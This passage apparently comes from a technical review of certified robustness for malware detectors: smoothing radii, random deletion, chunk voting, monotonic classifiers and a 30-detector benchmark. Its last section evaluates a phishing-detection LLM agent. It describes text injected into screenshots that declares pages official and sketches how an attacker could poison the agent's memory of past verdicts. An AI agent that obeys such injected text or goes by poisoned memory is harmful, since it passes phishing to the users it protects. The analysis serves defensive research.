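With noise of 0.25 and votes of 90% for malicious and 10% for benign, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. That allows a change of about 82 grey levels in a single pixel, or about 0.36 of a grey level in every pixel of a 224×224 picture.

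FGSM with a budget of two grey levels produces a perturbation of length 1.76, more than five times this radius. Changing a single byte from 0 to 255 produces a perturbation of length 1 if the byte maps to its own pixel. The guarantee therefore does not cover even faint attacks on the whole image, and it does not cover most large changes to single bytes. Such attacks may still fail, but the proof does not guarantee that they will.

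The system also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, and the cautious estimate of the true share is 0.78. With noise of 0.3, using 0.78 instead of 0.90 reduces the radius from 0.38 to 0.23.

Giri and colleagues apply smoothing to the same kind of file measurements that Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used. Their system removes some groups of measurements from each copy and adds noise to a tenth of the rest. The formula for the guarantee assumes noise on every input, so it does not establish one for their detector.

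The experiments also lack an adaptive attacker. They used a program that rewrites malware's instructions, but the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files. Adding random noise to 40% of the measurement groups as well lowered the undefended detector's detection rate to 84.1%, while the smoothed detector caught 99.6%. The smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen to cause errors.

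### Insertions and random deletion

Inserting bytes easily takes a file outside the certified radius. Suppose an attacker adds a zero to the front of the twelve-byte picture, and the converter drops the last byte to keep the size fixed. The top row changes from 77, 90, 144, 0 to 0, 77, 90, 144, and the values below it move too. The change has length 0.68, more than twice the radius of 0.32. In a 224×224 picture of encrypted data, where neighbouring values are unrelated, one inserted byte would produce a change of length 92.

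*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another. An inserted byte counts as one edit, however many pixels it shifts.

Their method smooths by deleting bytes instead of adding noise. Each byte has the same probability *q* of deletion, often 99% or more, and MalConv classifies what remains of each copy. If *q* is 99.5% and the attacker inserts one byte, 199 of every 200 copies lose that byte and could equally have come from the original file. After *r* edits, the chance that a copy contains no trace of them is at least *qʳ*, so the share of votes for the right answer can fall by at most 1 − *qʳ*. The majority is safe if

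*r* ≤ log(1.5 − *p*) / log *q*

With 90% of the votes and *q* at 99.5%, this covers up to 101 edits. Even a unanimous vote covers only 138. Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a public collection of Windows programs:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
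| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

MalConv is still 96.5% accurate with only one byte in 200. The medians are close to the highest values the formula allows, so the votes on a typical file must have been almost unanimous. On a second collection, however, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

A median guarantee of 137 edits matters for some kinds of evasion. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches made by a set of widely used detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the attacks on byte images make much larger changes. Content-shift inserts 4,096 bytes in the benchmark, about 30 times the median guarantee, and COPYCAT's additions can reach megabytes.

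Huang and colleagues also tested their detector outside its guarantee, against six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. They adapted the gradient-based attacks to the smoothing. Random deletion gave the lowest attack success rate in four of the six cases. For one attack, which moves blocks of code, it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. An image classifier might benefit less, because random deletion also changes which bytes sit above one another and so destroys vertical patterns.

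### Voting on pieces of a file

DRSM, by Saha and colleagues, splits a file into chunks, has MalConv classify each one and takes the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar method, with guarantees against overwritten stretches and insertions. The system can classify every chunk, so it computes the exact vote instead of estimating it from random copies.

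A file of 1,048,576 bytes contains 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes. Suppose 26 chunks look malicious and six benign. An attacker who overwrites a contiguous quarter of the file can affect at most nine chunks. If all nine change from malicious to benign, the vote is still 17 to 15 for malicious. For this kind of change, the guarantee covers far larger edits than the one from random deletion.

Appended bytes are a greater problem because they add votes. Twenty extra benign chunks, or about 655 kB, would produce a tie, and COPYCAT's 4.4 MB program would add about 134 chunks. Removing the overlay first would prevent this, but GAMMA could add the same content as new sections.

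Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks alter more than one region of the file. Do-nothing instructions scattered through a program can affect every chunk that contains code, and each insertion also shifts later bytes across chunk boundaries.

### Measurements an attacker can only increase

A guarantee can hold whatever the size of the change. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) start from what an attacker can do to a program without its source code. Such an attacker can easily add a section, for example, but will find it hard to remove one automatically. They chose 40 measurements that the attacker should only be able to increase, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

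They combine these with a monotonic classifier, whose suspicion score never falls when a measurement rises. If the original program scores above the malware threshold, every edited version must too, however many bytes the attacker adds.

To test this, they ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware files that each detector had recognised. They also tried EMBER features, a standard set of several thousand measurements. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

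| Measurements | Classifier | AUC | Malware that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen | Monotonic decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | Ordinary decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| EMBER | Monotonic decision trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER | Ordinary decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |

The monotonic trees provide the guarantee, but they were much worse at detecting malware than the ordinary ones. Most of the practical benefit came from the choice of measurements. With the 40 chosen measurements, even the ordinary classifiers resisted almost every attack, although the attacks were limited to 60 seconds and a determined attacker could take longer.

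A monotonic classifier's guarantee fails if an attacker can lower the feature values. EMBER's features include the share of each byte value, which an attacker can reduce by adding other bytes. The guarantee also doesn't transfer directly to byte images, because an attacker can darken or brighten the pixels of spare bytes and shift every pixel after an insertion.

Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, a network that learns from 1,033 example attacks to find combinations of measurements that attackers cannot lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent, the count of the original function falls, but the combined count of the two stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the malware. It is not guaranteed to resist kinds of edits that are missing from its examples.

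### Thirty detectors under the same attacks

These studies used different data and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. EXE-Bench trained all 30 detectors on the same 600,000 or so Windows programs and tested their robustness on 5,000 unpacked files. It used content-shift, GAMMA and an attack that rewrites the old DOS header. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times and keep the most successful edits. The robustness score, from 0 to 1, summarises how much malware a detector still catches as the amount of altered data rises into the megabytes.

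| Detector | Input | Undefended | Random deletion | Fixed-size chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | EMBER features | 0.80 | – | – |
| BBDnn | First 100 kB | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | First 500 kB | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | First 500 kB | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 256×256 byte image | 0.01 | – | – |

The benchmark's only image model, a ResNet18, tied for last place in robustness despite an F1 score of 0.97 on ordinary test files. The researchers strongly advise against using image-based detectors in production. Their evidence is discouraging, but it covers only this network at one image size, with no defence added.

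The decision trees ranked first in robustness, accuracy on ordinary files and performance on programs from later years. The researchers credit the expert knowledge built into the EMBER features. These features alone don't prevent attacks, since an attacker who could set them directly fooled Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's undefended network 72.3% of the time. Having to edit a working program gives an attacker much less control over them.

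Smoothing helped the two weakest byte-reading networks but made BBDnn and MalConv less robust, probably because GAMMA fills many of the pieces with data from harmless programs, and those pieces then vote for benign. Undefended BBDnn reads only the first 100 kB of a file, so it doesn't read much of the added material. Its high score may therefore reflect where these attacks put their bytes, and an attack aimed at the first 100 kB might do better.

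Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tested them only on files optimised against other models. This should have favoured the smoothed detectors, which makes BBDnn's losses more striking. On the other hand, memory limits forced the researchers to shorten the files for random deletion, and they used 100 copies of each file, while a certificate would take about 4,000. The benchmark is a fair test of whether smoothing stops large additions, but not of guarantees that cover around 100 bytes.

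### Checking a screenshot against other evidence

A phishing detector can compare the screenshot with other information about the page. *MemoPhishAgent* (February 2026) describes a language-model agent that does this with five tools. The agent can read the page's text, examine the whole screenshot or individual images, search the web, and follow links and redirects. It chooses its next tool based on what it has found so far.

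The agent also stores past investigations. For each new page, it extracts a few keywords from the text and screenshot and looks for similar cases. If it finds enough, it returns their majority verdict without a new investigation. If it finds only a few, it uses them as examples.

On 2,765 addresses from social media, 516 of them phishing, the agent caught 91.4% of the phishing pages, and 92.6% of its warnings were correct. Without the screenshot tool, it still caught 88.6%, but only 72.9% of its warnings were correct. It caught far fewer without the page text (72.8%) or the memory (63.7%). The screenshot tool therefore mainly helped the agent avoid false alarms, and an attacker who fooled only that tool might gain little.

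The robustness test used written instructions instead of pixel noise. The researchers added text to screenshots of phishing pages at 500 addresses on well-known platforms. The text declared each page an official site of the platform's owner. They compared the agent with MLLM, a system that identifies the brand from the screenshot and checks it against the address.

| System | Phishing caught, before | Phishing caught, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
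|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM | 80% | 52% | 83% | 50% |
| MemoPhishAgent | 90% | 88% | 96% | 86% |

The attack exploited MLLM's two-step design, so the test is better evidence of MLLM's weakness than of the agent's strength. The accuracy figures are also puzzling. The agent's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, but the share of phishing pages it missed rose by only two. Most of the loss must therefore come from harmless pages, which the researchers do not describe altering.

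A phisher controls the page's text, pictures, code and links, and could make them all consistent with a legitimate page. The phisher might also publish other pages that describe the site as legitimate, so that a web search seems to confirm it. The researchers did not test either possibility.

Attackers could also exploit the agent's memory. The researchers assume that attackers cannot modify it, but the keywords come from content that attackers control. A phishing page designed to resemble several harmless pages in the memory might receive their verdict without a new investigation. An attacker could publish the harmless pages first and wait for the agent to process them.

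The closest test reversed some of the stored verdicts at random. The share of phishing caught fell from 91.4% to 84.3% when a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, and to 74.9% when half were. The researchers conclude that memory cannot directly force a wrong answer, but under their own rules, a majority of wrong verdicts among enough similar cases would force one. An attacker could also concentrate false examples on one kind of page, which would do more damage there than scattering the same number at random.
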